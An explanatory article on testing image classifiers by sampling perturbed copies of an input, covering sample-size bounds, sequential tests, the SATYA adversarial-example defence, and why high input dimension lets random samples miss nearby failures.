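# Testing a classifier by sampling around an input, and how input dimension limits the test

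## What does it mean to check a decision by sampling around an input?

A conformance check tests one decision of a machine-learning classifier. A tester makes many copies of the input, alters each one slightly and at random, runs the classifier on them, and counts how often the decision stays the same. If the classifier labels a photograph "sailboat" and gives 970 of 1,000 altered copies the same label, the decision scores 0.97. Names for this kind of score include conformance, label stability and probabilistic robustness, which do not always mean exactly the same thing.

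### Classifiers and their scores

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might classify a photograph as "cat" or "truck", or a retinal scan as one of three diseases or "normal". The classifiers in this literature are mostly neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples. A network receives its input as a list of numbers, and the length of that list is the input dimension, d. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has d = 784. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image networks, has three values per pixel, so d = 150,528.

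The network computes one raw score per class, the logit, and its decision is the class with the largest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. The largest of these numbers is the softmax confidence. With two classes and logits of 2 and 0, the confidence is 0.88; with logits of 4 and 0, it is 0.98.

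Classifiers have particular trouble with two kinds of input. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make the classifier err. The US standards institute NIST (2025) describes such inputs as similar to the original sample, by some measure of distance, but given a prediction the attacker chose. An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the training data. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) divides these into covariate shift, where the feature values change (the same road signs in fog), and semantic shift, where new classes appear (a letter given to a digit classifier).

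### The definition, and what it leaves open

Write f(x) for the classifier's decision on input x. The conformance of f at x is

$$c(x) = P[f(x + \delta) = f(x)], \qquad \delta \sim D,$$

the probability that the decision survives a random perturbation δ. D is the perturbation distribution, the rule by which the tester draws random neighbours of x. One minus the conformance is the failure probability. For a large network nobody can compute c(x) exactly, so the tester draws n neighbours and reports the fraction that keep the original decision:

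$$\hat{c}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(x + \delta_i) = f(x)].$$

(Blurring an image is not naturally a matter of adding noise. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, gives the more general form, in which the tester draws a neighbour x′ from some distribution around x.)

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, instead use the failure probability and define failure in terms of the logits. For each neighbour, they take the largest logit among the other classes and subtract the logit of the class the network chose for the original input. A result of zero or more is a failure. Unlike a plain count of failures, this also shows how close each neighbour came to failing, so a neighbour with a result of −0.1 came much closer than one with −8.

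Conformance can be calculated only after D is chosen. A classifier with two features can show how much that choice affects the result. The classifier outputs "A" when the first feature exceeds 2 and "B" otherwise, and ignores the second feature. For the input (3, 5), the decision is A and the distance to the boundary is 1.

| How the tester draws neighbours | Conformance |
|---|---|
| Uniformly from the disc of radius 2 around the input | 0.80 |
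| By adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 to each feature | 0.84 |
| By a mild edit: multiplying both features by 0.9 or by 1.1 | 1.00 |
| By replacing one feature, picked at random, with a baseline value of 0 | 0.50 |

The classifier and the input are the same in every row. The disc and the Gaussian have the same standard deviation in each feature, but they give different results because their shapes differ. The mild edit never brings the first feature below 2.7. Replacement flips the decision whenever it applies to the first feature, which is half the time. This rate also depends on the baseline input, a reference input (such as an all-black image) that supplies the replacement values. With a baseline of 4 instead of 0, the conformance would be 1.

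Real networks behave the same way. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence*, applied six mild edits to images: a two-degree rotation, small changes of brightness and contrast, faint noise, slight blur and JPEG compression. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, JPEG compression flipped 21.7% of decisions on average across four networks, while the brightness change flipped 2.8%. Yet the brightness change moved the images about twice as far in Euclidean distance as JPEG compression did, so the size of a perturbation is a poor guide to its effect. On a set of small retinal scans, the two-degree rotation left every image unchanged, so one of the six edits automatically counted as agreement.

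The shape of the noise matters even when its size is limited. In *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) let every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image move by at most 16 of its 255 steps. A ResNet-18, a widely used image network, kept its decision on 97.21% of neighbours under uniform noise, 95.28% under Gaussian noise and 95.13% under Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. They then trained a model to search, within the same limit, for a noise distribution that would change the network's decision as often as possible, and the figure fell to 76.29%. A tester is supposed to justify the choice of distribution by the classifier's intended use, but Wang and colleagues point out that the true distribution of disturbances is rarely known in advance.

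### Three tasks for the same samples

A tester who samples around an input may be trying to do one of three things:

- Estimate the average. What is c(x), to within a few percentage points?
- Find or measure a rare failure. Perhaps one neighbour in a million changes the decision, and the tester wants either an example of one or a trustworthy figure for how rare they are.
- Exclude every failure. The tester fixes a neighbourhood, meaning the set of inputs that count as close to x (all images within some distance, for instance), and wants to know that no input in it changes the decision. This property is worst-case robustness.

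The two-feature classifier shows how much these differ. If the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise is reduced to 0.2, the boundary is five standard deviations away and the failure probability is about 3 in 10 million. A tester who draws 1,000 neighbours will almost certainly report a conformance of 1.00. That is an excellent estimate of the average, but it is close to useless as a measurement of the rare failure, because a failure probability of 1 in 100,000 would almost always have produced the same report. It would also be false to conclude that every input within distance 2 gets the same label, since subtracting 1 from the first feature gives B.

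The same gap appears in the ResNet-18 experiment. Under uniform noise, the network's decision stayed the same 97.21% of the time. When Wang and colleagues ran AutoAttack, a standard suite of deliberate attacks, within the same limit, it succeeded on every image, for a score of 0.00%. The two figures are consistent because the first is an average over random neighbours and the second is the result of a search for the worst one.

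Zhao sorts robustness research by four questions. Three concern extremes: whether an adversarial example exists in the neighbourhood at all, how large the neighbourhood can grow before one appears, and which neighbour does the most damage. The fourth is how probable failure is, which covers both ordinary averages and rare events. A method that samples randomly can still belong with the first three. Randomized smoothing, for example, classifies by a vote over noisy copies of the input, but Zhao groups it with the extremes because its purpose is to certify a safe radius.

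Which task matters depends on what can go wrong. Webb and colleagues argue that most applications tolerate some risk, so it is enough to show that the failure probability is below a threshold. Their example is a network that recognises objects in the path of a self-driving car. The network will almost certainly not be perfectly robust, and it is probably too large to verify formally anyway, but the manufacturer still has to decide whether to deploy it. Their argument seems right for sensor noise and bad weather, but it is much weaker against an attacker, who picks the worst neighbour available rather than drawing one at random. Also, one failing neighbour proves that failures exist, while a run of samples without any is only statistical evidence that they are rare.

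### A stable decision can be wrong

The definition of conformance does not include the correct label. A classifier that answers "cat" to every input has a conformance of 1 everywhere, under every perturbation distribution, even though it misclassifies everything that isn't a cat. A correct decision can also have low conformance because the input lies near a decision boundary.

Stable errors also occur in practice. On the retinal scans, Kalita and Singh measured an accuracy of 0.629 for a ResNet-18, while its average label stability (the fraction of the six edits that kept the prediction) was 0.913. Excluding the rotation that did nothing lowers the stability to about 0.90. Even if every correct decision survived all five remaining edits, the wrong decisions must have survived at least about 72% of theirs on average. Part of the cause is a difference in class frequencies. Nearly half of the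 training scans were normal and only 8% showed drusen, a type of deposit under the retina, whereas the test set held the four classes in equal numbers. A network trained on such data favours the common classes, and mild edits do not change that. Correcting for the changed class frequencies closed about 40% of the gap between accuracy and consistency, and the rest is unexplained.

Stability is also weak evidence that an input resembles the training data. Engineers design image networks to give the same answer when an object moves across the frame. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) points out that using a network's predictions to signal covariate shift directly conflicts with this design. A network that generalises well to foggy road signs should make stable decisions about them.

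Some papers compare each neighbour's class with the network's original decision, while others compare it with the true label. Zhao and Webb and colleagues use the original decision, which is conformance as defined above. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of training methods, describes probabilistic robustness as the chance that the prediction "remains unchanged", but its formula counts agreement with the true label. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) also uses the true label. It reports that a ResNet-18 scored 40.20% on bowel-tissue images under motion blur and 77.03% under a change of colour saturation. These scores mix fragility with inaccuracy unless the images that the network already got wrong are left out.

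Conformance and the true-label score are equal whenever the original decision is correct. Wang and colleagues use the true label, but they first discard the images that the network misclassifies, so their percentages can be read as conformance. When the network misclassifies an input and gives nearly all the samples around it the same wrong label, conformance is near 1 and the true-label score is near 0. A tester in the field does not know the true label and can compute only conformance.

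### Why not read off the softmax confidence?

The network already gives a number between 0 and 1 with every decision, its softmax confidence, without extra computation. But this number can be high on wrong answers and even on meaningless inputs. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network that recognises handwritten digits, and its confidence averaged 91%. On test images that the networks got wrong, confidence averaged 86% for digits and 80% for CIFAR-10. They attribute this to the exponential in the softmax function, because a small addition to a logit can change the output a lot.

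Their overall conclusion was more favorable than these figures suggest. Given one right and one wrong answer at random, the right one had the higher confidence about 97% of the time for digits and 93% for CIFAR-10. So softmax confidence ranked answers quite well, even though it was misleading as a probability of being correct, and any rival score has to rank them better to be worth using. Overconfidence also varies between designs. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) cites work that found accurate modern networks systematically overconfident, and other work that found vision transformers, a newer design, better in this respect than the older convolutional networks.

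There are repairs, but they need material that a user may not have. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by a constant, which an engineer tunes on labelled examples held back from training. Ensembles compare the answers of several separately trained networks. *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks* (Jha, Raj and colleagues, 2019) considers a user who has only the trained model, because privacy, security or some other constraint keeps the data out of reach. A conformance check suits that user well because it requires only the ability to run the classifier again on altered inputs. Checking six edits takes seven runs instead of one.

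Jha and colleagues illustrate how the check is meant to work with a photograph of a yawl, a two-masted sailing boat. The network classifies it correctly, and still does when they mask the parts of the image that contributed most to the decision. They then add a patch designed to make the network classify the image as a banana, and it does. When they mask the most influential parts of the patched image, the network classifies many of the samples as a yawl again, because the false decision depended on a small area. Their attribution-based confidence (ABC) score is the fraction of these masked samples that get the same classification as the unmasked image.

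They targeted the influential features instead of drawing neighbours evenly from all around the input. They did so because they held that estimating conformance by sampling the neighbourhood "becomes exponentially difficult with an increase in the dimension of the input". The question is whether that is true, and for which of the three tasks.

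## How many samples does it take to estimate conformance?

The number of samples needed to estimate an average depends on how accurate the estimate has to be and how confident the tester wants to be in it, not on the input dimension. Rare failures take many more samples to detect.

### Why the number of features drops out

However many values the input has, the tester writes down only a yes or a no for each sample, and a yes comes up with probability c(x). So the problem is the same as estimating the bias of a coin by tossing it. Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, limits how far the observed fraction is likely to be from the true probability:

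$$P\big[\,|\hat{c}(x) - c(x)| \ge \varepsilon\,\big] \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Here ε is the error the tester will tolerate. If the tester accepts a probability α of a larger error, setting the right-hand side equal to α and solving for n gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

At 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and ln(2/α) is ln(40), or about 3.69. For an error of 0.05, dividing this by 2 × 0.0025 gives 738 samples. An error of 0.01 requires 18,445. The formula does not contain d, so these numbers are the same for a classifier with 2 features and one with 150,528.

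| Tolerated error | Samples at 95% confidence | Samples at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 738 | 1,521 |
| 0.01 | 18,445 | 38,005 |
| 0.001 | 1,844,440 | 3,800,452 |

Raising the confidence of an estimate takes relatively few extra samples, but making the error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many. Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, calculate that estimating a probability to within 0.0005 at 99% confidence would take over 55 million samples, or more than 1,083 GPU hours for a 152-layer network. The number is this high partly because they use a looser inequality than Hoeffding's, which gives about 10.6 million samples for the same error and confidence.

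Hoeffding's inequality gives a wider margin of error than necessary when conformance is close to 1, because its bound has to hold for the worst case, a conformance of 0.5. If the classifier gives 970 of 1,000 neighbours the same decision as the input, the inequality gives a margin of ±0.043. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which comes directly from the binomial distribution, is 0.957 to 0.980.

The calculation assumes that the samples are independent and that the classifier always gives the same answer to the same input. The second assumption can fail slightly. *ProCerDCL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied compilers, which convert a trained network into faster code. For one compiled network, running each neighbour alone instead of in a batch of 256 changed 4 of 25,088 decisions. This makes no difference to an estimate with an error of 0.01, but it would matter to a tester looking for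 failures at a rate of 1 in 10,000.

Each sample does take more computation when the input dimension is higher, because a larger image needs more random numbers and more work to classify. For a typical image network, this computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of pixels, not exponentially.

Sample counts from real networks agree with the theory. Li and colleagues searched for the largest noise radius at which they could certify that at most 1% of random neighbours change the decision. With one of the two compilers, one version of their method used an average of 141,500 samples per input for a small network classifying 28 by 28 pixel images of digits. For a ResNet-18, it used 111,400 on CIFAR-10 and 205,000 on 224 by 224 photographs. The photographs have 192 times as many values as the digit images but took only about 45% more samples. Part of the increase probably comes from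 the search procedure, which starts at a radius of 0.1 and tries more radii when the final radius is large.

### Rare failures cost more

If each sample has probability p of changing the classifier's decision, which counts as a failure, the chance of seeing no failures in n samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1%, 100 samples contain no failures 37% of the time. The chance of seeing no failures falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so n samples without a failure give a 95% upper bound on p of about 3/n. For 1,000 samples, that bound is about 0.3%. Lowering it to one in a million takes about 3 million samples without a failure. If one sample fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the tester needs about 4.7 million samples.

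Measuring how rare a failure is takes even more samples. To estimate a failure probability near one in a million to within 10% of its value, at 95% confidence, a tester needs to observe about 384 failures, which takes about 384 million samples.

Baluta and colleagues report an average of 0.003 seconds per sample for large image networks. At that speed, testing a single input takes 55 seconds with 18,445 samples and two and a half hours with 3 million. Meeting a safety standard can take far more samples. Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, cite aviation guidance that the most serious failure conditions should have a probability of at most one in a billion per operating hour. Applying that figure to a single decision would take 3 billion clean samples, or about 104 days. Levy and Katz call direct sampling infeasible for failures this rare, and instead extrapolate from a few hundred samples by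 fitting a normal distribution.

Input dimension can affect the number of samples needed indirectly, by making failures rarer. In a high-dimensional space, a random step seldom goes in a direction that causes a failure, so failures can be very rare even when one is close to the input. At a given failure rate, though, dimension makes no difference. Excluding a one-in-a-million failure rate takes as many samples with 2 features as with 150,528. Since 3/n never reaches zero, no number of clean samples can exclude every failure in a continuous neighbourhood.

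### Stopping when the evidence is sufficient

A fixed number of samples is wasteful in easy cases. If 40 of the first 50 neighbours change the decision, the tester does not need another 18,395 to conclude that conformance is below 0.9. But the tester cannot validly recompute an ordinary 95% interval after every sample and stop as soon as it supports a conclusion. Each check adds another chance of error, so the total chance of a wrong conclusion rises above 5%.

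The classic solution is the sequential probability ratio test of Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. The tester chooses two candidate values for the conformance, a low one p₀ and a high one p₁, and a tolerated error rate e. After n samples, of which s kept the decision, the tester computes how much better p₁ explains the results than p₀ does:

$$\Lambda = \frac{p_1^{\,s}(1-p_1)^{n-s}}{p_0^{\,s}(1-p_0)^{n-s}}.$$

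If Λ reaches (1 − e)/e, the tester stops and accepts p₁. If it falls to e/(1 − e), the tester stops and accepts p₀. Otherwise the tester draws another sample.

With p₀ = 0.90, p₁ = 0.99 and e = 0.01, the upper threshold is 99 and the lower one is 1/99. Each neighbour that keeps the decision multiplies Λ by 1.1, and each one that changes it divides Λ by 10. The test therefore ends in favour of 0.99 if the first 49 neighbours all keep the decision, and in favour of 0.90 if the first two both change it.

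Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer samples on average. Their proof applies to a choice between two fixed conformance values. When the true conformance lies between them, the test can take many samples to reach a decision, so practical versions have a maximum number of samples.

Newer methods do not need two candidate values. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that stay valid however often the tester checks the results. One way to construct them is to suppose that a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on each result, at odds that would be fair if the conformance were some value p. If the conformance is p, the gambler's chance of ever reaching 1,000 units is at most 1 in 1,000, so the tester can rule out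 p at 99.9% confidence if the gambler gets there. The same calculation works for every p at once, and the values not yet ruled out form the interval.

On CIFAR-10, Voráček's method needed an average of 531 samples to decide whether a network's leading class under noise was common enough to pass a threshold. An earlier method, which checks at up to four preset sample sizes, needed 1,976, and the usual practice was to draw 100,000. Early stopping does not help in the same way when the tester wants to estimate how common the class is rather than get a yes-or-no answer. Narrowing the confidence interval to a width of 0.02, or 0.01 either way, took 47,000 to 49,000 samples at 99.9% confidence, more than the 38,005 that Hoeffding's inequality requires when the sample size is fixed in advance.

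PROVERO, a tool from Baluta and colleagues, also decides whether a failure probability is below a threshold, starting with the tests that need the fewest samples. If the threshold is 0.1 and the true value is 0.3, it needs 4,246 samples. Across their benchmarks, it used between 27 and 687 times fewer samples than their estimation method. The upper figure somewhat overstates the saving because its baseline is the 55 million samples. Against the 10.6 million from Hoeffding's bound, PROVERO would use about 130 times fewer.

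Li and colleagues replaced PROVERO's series of tests with a single sequential test that can also return "inconclusive". PROVERO needed 3.6 to 4.2 times as many samples as the new test. In their main application, a failure is a neighbour that the original network and its compiled version label differently. When failures were scarce, the new test needed about 12,400 samples to accept that the failure probability was at most 1 in 1,000, and about 128,800 for 1 in 10,000. The 3/n rule predicts this tenfold increase. A single check at 99% confidence would have needed about 4,600 and 46,000 samples without failures, so allowing repeated checks required nearly three times as many samples.

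The number of samples needed rises steeply when the true failure probability is close to the threshold. With stronger noise, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 took about 2 million samples per input at the 1-in-10,000 threshold, and the test accepted only 1 of 50 inputs. Common failures take fewer samples to detect. When a compiler bug changed 6.5% of decisions, the test rejected the faulty version after a median of about 1,000 samples.

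### SATYA: sampling on spheres in 154,587 dimensions

*SATYA* (Raj, Pullum and colleagues, 2017) introduced an early defence against adversarial examples that used Wald's test. Raj's doctoral dissertation, *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2020), describes the method in full. Raj also co-authored the paper by Jha and colleagues, and the dissertation repeats the claim that sampling becomes exponentially difficult. Yet SATYA samples around images with 227 × 227 × 3 = 154,587 values and often needs no more than 200 samples.

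The adversarial images came from DeepFool, an attack that alters an image step by step until the network's label changes. Raj first tried plain sampling, in which he classified random points on a sphere around the adversarial image and took the most common label. To get each point, he drew one normally distributed number for each of the 154,587 values and scaled the whole list to the chosen radius. At a radius of 500, the root-mean-square change per value is only about 1.3 units.

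The second method, SATYA proper, first uses the network's gradients to push the image towards the network's second-choice label until the label flips. It then uses binary search to find a point on the boundary between the two labels, and samples on a sphere around that point. Raj tested both methods on two older image networks, CaffeNet and GoogLeNet, with 1,000 images per network. The table shows how often each method recovered the right label.

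| Radius | CaffeNet, plain | GoogLeNet, plain | CaffeNet, boundary point | GoogLeNet, boundary point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.7% | 6.7% | 97.4% | 97.0% |
| 100 | 21.9% | 8.0% | 96.3% | 97.3% |
| 200 | 58.3% | 33.2% | 95.2% | 97.4% |
| 500 | 92.6% | 94.0% | 92.6% | 97.7% |
| 1,000 | 90.8% | 97.0% | 89.6% | 96.3% |
| 1,500 | 89.2% | 96.3% | 88.6% | 95.6% |
| 2,000 | 86.4% | 94.5% | 85.8% | 94.1% |
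| 3,000 | 79.2% | 91.0% | 78.3% | 91.5% |
| 5,000 | 64.1% | 83.7% | 63.5% | 83.4% |

Plain sampling worked best at a radius of 500 for CaffeNet and 1,000 for GoogLeNet, and it almost always failed at 50. More samples would not have helped at 50, because the wrong label wins the vote around most of these images at that radius. At very large radii, the noise starts to produce other labels as well. The tester therefore has to choose a radius that suits the network and how far the attack has moved the image past the boundary. Starting from the boundary point makes small radii work, although accuracy still falls at large ones.

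For the main experiment, Raj used the boundary point with a radius of 200, on 50,000 images per network. Wald's test compared two values for the probability that a sample gets the second-choice label, p₀ = 0.47 and p₁ = 0.53, with an error rate of one in a million and a maximum of 2,000 samples. With these settings, the test stops when the second-choice label leads or trails all the others combined by 115 samples, and the majority decides the label. SATYA recovered the right label for 95.76% of the adversarial images for CaffeNet and 97.43% for GoogLeNet. On a separate set of 10,000 images, it beat plain sampling at its best radius by 2.12 and 1.14 percentage points respectively, so most of the benefit came from sampling at a suitable radius.

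The "right label" in these results is probably the label the network gave the image before the attack. CaffeNet classified only 73.76% of the unaltered images correctly, so the method seems unlikely to have recovered the true label for 95.76% of the altered ones.

About half of CaffeNet's adversarial images and about 80% of GoogLeNet's needed at most 200 samples, and only a small fraction needed more than 1,000. A test can finish within 200 samples only if about 79% of them fall on one side. Images the network had originally classified with a confidence between 0.4 and 0.6 needed more than five times as many samples as those with a confidence above 0.8. The slowest adversarial image took 27 seconds on a single graphics card of the time.

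The method also changed some correct decisions on clean images. CaffeNet's accuracy fell from 73.76% to 71.99%. GoogLeNet's fell from 78.19% to either 77.97% or 77.54% (the dissertation gives both figures). Raj reports a false positive rate below 2% for SATYA, but that figure matches the net loss of accuracy. By the dissertation's counts, SATYA changed the label of 1,808 of the 36,882 clean images that CaffeNet had classified correctly, or 4.9%. The net loss is smaller because SATYA also corrected 919 images that CaffeNet had got wrong.

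These experiments used a fixed attack that was not designed to evade the check. SATYA considers only the network's top two labels, which Raj says works because DeepFool stops at the first wrong label, leaving the right one in second place. An attacker who knew about the check could keep changing the image until the right label was third or lower. Raj suggests extending SATYA to compare more than two labels. The attacker could also move the image further past the boundary. Plain sampling would then need a larger radius, and at a radius of 3,000 it already recovered only 79.2% of CaffeNet's labels.

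## Why can random samples miss the change that matters?

A thousand random samples estimate an average over the input's neighbourhood equally well in 2 dimensions or 150,528, but they can all miss a failure very close to the input. In a high-dimensional neighbourhood, a random step almost never goes far in the one direction that would change the classifier's decision. Ruling out every failure is even harder, because a tester who can only query the classifier must check every part of the neighbourhood.

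### Covering the whole neighbourhood

Suppose a tester wants to show that no input within distance R of x changes the classifier's decision. Testing one input reveals nothing about the inputs around it unless the tester knows how fast the winning class's lead (its logit minus the largest other logit) can change. If the lead has Lipschitz constant L, a step of length s changes it by at most L × s. For example, if the lead at a tested input is 6 and L is 2, the lead cannot fall to zero at any distance less than 3, so the decision is the same throughout a ball of radius 3 around that input. The tester then has to cover the whole neighbourhood of x with such balls.

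Covering a ball of radius R in d dimensions with balls of radius R/2 takes at least 2^d of them, because halving a ball's radius divides its volume by 2^d. In two dimensions this bound is 4, but the discs have to overlap, so the actual minimum is 7. In general, the minimum lies between 2^d and 5^d. For a digit image of 784 pixels, 2^d is about 10^236, and for a colour photograph with 150,528 values, it is about 10^45,313.

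Choosing the test inputs more cleverly doesn't help. Suppose R is 6, L is 2 and every test so far has returned a lead of 6. A classifier with a lead of 6 everywhere would produce these results. So would one whose lead drops to zero at one point and climbs back to 6 at a distance of 3 from it, as long as no test input lies within 3 of that point. In that case, the tester cannot tell the two classifiers apart.

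This argument depends on what the tester knows. Without a Lipschitz constant, the dip could be arbitrarily narrow, and no finite number of tests would exclude it. With more knowledge, far fewer queries can be enough. If the tester knows that the classifier is linear and can read its score, the tester can find every weight with d + 1 well-chosen queries (785 for the digit), then use a short formula to calculate the exact distance to the boundary. With access to a neural network's weights, a verifier can also analyze the network directly instead of covering the space. This is hard in general. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that computing worst-case robustness exactly means solving an NP-hard problem for every input, and no known algorithm solves all such problems quickly. But the verifier doesn't need to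 make 2^d queries, and some networks are much easier to verify than the worst case.

If all the failures lie inside one ball with half the neighbourhood's radius, a uniformly random sample lands in that ball with probability at most 2^−d, where d is the input dimension. For the digit, the conformance would then differ from 1 only around the 236th decimal place.

### How far does a random step go towards the boundary?

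Random samples can miss a failing region even when it is large. Suppose the decision boundary is flat and lies at distance r from the input, and every point beyond the boundary fails. Half of the entire space then fails. The tester draws samples from a sphere of radius R around the input, with R larger than r.

Only the part of each step that points towards the boundary matters. The squares of a step's d components add up to R², and by symmetry each square averages R²/d. So a step of length R typically moves only about R/√d towards the boundary or away from it. If R is 1, that is 0.1 in 100 dimensions and 0.0026 in 150,528. The fraction of samples that end up beyond the boundary satisfies

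$$P[\text{beyond the boundary}] \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{d\,r^2}{2R^2}\right).$$

The part of the sphere beyond the boundary is a spherical cap. The table shows the cap's share of the sphere's surface for r = 0.1 and R = 1.

| Input dimension | Upper bound from the formula | Actual share, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.0067 | 0.00077 |
| 10,000 | 1.9 × 10⁻²² | 6 × 10⁻²⁴ |
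| 150,528 | 1.4 × 10⁻³²⁷ | 3 × 10⁻³³¹ |

In every row, the samples lie ten times as far from the input as the nearest failure does. With 100 features, about one sample in six fails. With 10,000 features, finding the first failure would take about 16 trillion years on average, at 0.003 seconds per sample.

Mathematicians call the underlying phenomenon concentration of measure. Nearly all the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to the equator, no matter which direction is chosen as the pole. More generally, any function that changes slowly enough across the sphere has almost the same value over most of the surface. If the winning class's lead is such a function, 1,000 random samples will show almost the same lead, and their agreement reveals little about how small the lead can get elsewhere on the sphere.

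### The answer depends on the scaling

The table keeps the length of the step fixed while the number of features grows. Testers often fix the noise per feature instead. If they add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every feature, the length of the step is about σ√d, so it grows with the dimension. The part that points towards the boundary has standard deviation σ whatever the dimension is. The fraction of samples beyond a flat boundary is then

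$$P[\text{beyond the boundary}] = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. With r = 0.1 and σ = 0.1, the fraction is 0.16 for every d. The typical step has length 1 when d is 100, which matches the first row of the table, and length 39 when d is 150,528.

So one tester could report that failures become extremely rare as the dimension grows, and another that dimension has no effect, even if both were testing flat boundaries at the same distance r. Both results depend on how r compares with R/√d, which is how far a random step typically moves towards the boundary.

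The appropriate scaling depends on what the neighbourhood is meant to represent. Sensor noise affects every pixel, so the perturbation has a greater Euclidean length in an image with more pixels. A limit on the total Euclidean length of a change stays the same regardless of the number of pixels.

The distance to the boundary can also change with the dimension. Suppose a classifier receives digits enlarged from 28 by 28 to 56 by 56 pixels and averages each block of four pixels before classifying. The averaging halves the noise, so a boundary that was one standard deviation away is now two away, and the fraction of failures falls from 0.16 to 0.023. Here the higher input dimension makes the decision more stable under the same noise per pixel, but makes the remaining failures harder to find by sampling.

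### How much longer must random noise be?

With a flat boundary, random noise must be about 0.43√d times as long as the shortest change that flips the decision before 1% of samples fail, where d is the input dimension. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) proved bounds on this factor for all linear classifiers in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*. At a failure rate of 1%, the bounds are 0.31√d and 1.07√d.

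One illustration uses images that contain one vertical or one horizontal line. Every pixel is also slightly brighter in the vertical class and slightly darker in the horizontal class. A linear classifier can get every image right by adding up the brightness, without using the direction of the line. With 2,500 pixels and a brightness shift of 0.002, darkening every pixel by 0.002 moves a vertical image to the decision boundary. Random noise is much less effective because its ups and downs mostly cancel in the sum. Its standard deviation must reach about 0.043 per pixel before 1% of samples change the decision. At that level, a noisy image is about 21 times as far from the original as the darkened image is.

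Fawzi and colleagues also measured the gap on real images, using support vector machines, an older kind of classifier. The linear version has a flat boundary and the polynomial versions have curved ones. The classifiers had to tell handwritten fours from fives and airplanes from cars. The researchers scaled every image to a length of 1, estimated the smallest change that flipped the decision, and found the longest random noise that flipped the decision on at most 1% of 500 samples.

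| Task and classifier | Smallest change found | Random noise at 1% failures | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, linear | 0.08 | 0.97 | 12 |
| Digits, quadratic | 0.19 | 2.15 | 11 |
| Digits, cubic | 0.24 | 2.51 | 10 |
| Photographs, linear | 0.04 | 0.94 | 24 |
| Photographs, quadratic | 0.03 | 0.73 | 24 |
| Photographs, cubic | 0.04 | 0.89 | 22 |

The flat-boundary calculation predicts a ratio of 12 for the 784-pixel digits and 24 for the photographs, which have 3,072 values. The measured ratios are very close to these predictions, although those for photographs could be off by several units because the smallest changes are rounded to two decimals. For the linear digit classifier, noise almost as long as the image left 99% of decisions unchanged, while a deliberate change of 0.08 was enough to flip one.

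### Choosing the worst direction within a random subspace

An attacker may control only some of the ways in which an input can change. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) study this intermediate case in *Robustness of classifiers*. They pick m random directions, allow any combination of them, and look for the shortest change that flips the decision. For a linear classifier, this change is about √(d/m) times as long as the shortest change overall. The factor is 1 when m equals d, because every change is then allowed. With only one random direction (m = 1), the factor is of the order of √d, though it varies a lot from one direction to the next.

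The square root makes partial control surprisingly powerful. With 1% of the dimensions, the required change is only ten times as long as the unrestricted one, which may still be too small to see. In one demonstration, the available changes were combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at different positions and sizes, with about 228 input dimensions for every available one. Fawzi and colleagues found a combination that made the network label the image "pineapple" but was invisible to the eye. (Their theorem covers random subspaces, so this example goes slightly beyond it.)

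Experiments measured the effect on four image networks, with 1,000 images each. When m is one hundredth of d, the theory predicts a factor of 10.

| Network and images | Average factor measured at m = d/100 |
|---|---|
| LeNet, digits | 10.5 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 11.0 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet photographs | 10.4 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet photographs | 10.4 |

Neural networks have curved boundaries, so the theorem needs a condition on the curvature. At each point of the boundary between two classes, the radius of the largest ball that touches the boundary there without crossing it measures how sharply the boundary bends. The smallest such radius must be at least 5d/m times the distance from the input to the boundary, multiplied by a constant that is near 1 when m is large. This is at least 500 times the distance for m = d/100, and more than 750,000 times for a single random direction in 150,528 dimensions.

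This condition is demanding, and the evidence that it holds is partial. Fawzi and colleagues judged the true curvature too hard to estimate in high dimensions, so they drew two-dimensional slices of the boundaries instead. The boundaries looked nearly flat, except where two of them met. If the slices from one of the networks are representative, its boundary satisfies the condition for m = d/1,000, which is still far more than a single direction.

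Raj's tests of plain sampling, run alongside SATYA, show that slight curvature can matter a great deal. If there were a single flat boundary, a vote over a sphere around an adversarial image could never recover the original label, because the image and more than half of the sphere would be on the wrong side at every radius. The vote did recover the label for many of these images, so the region with the wrong label must curve away around them.

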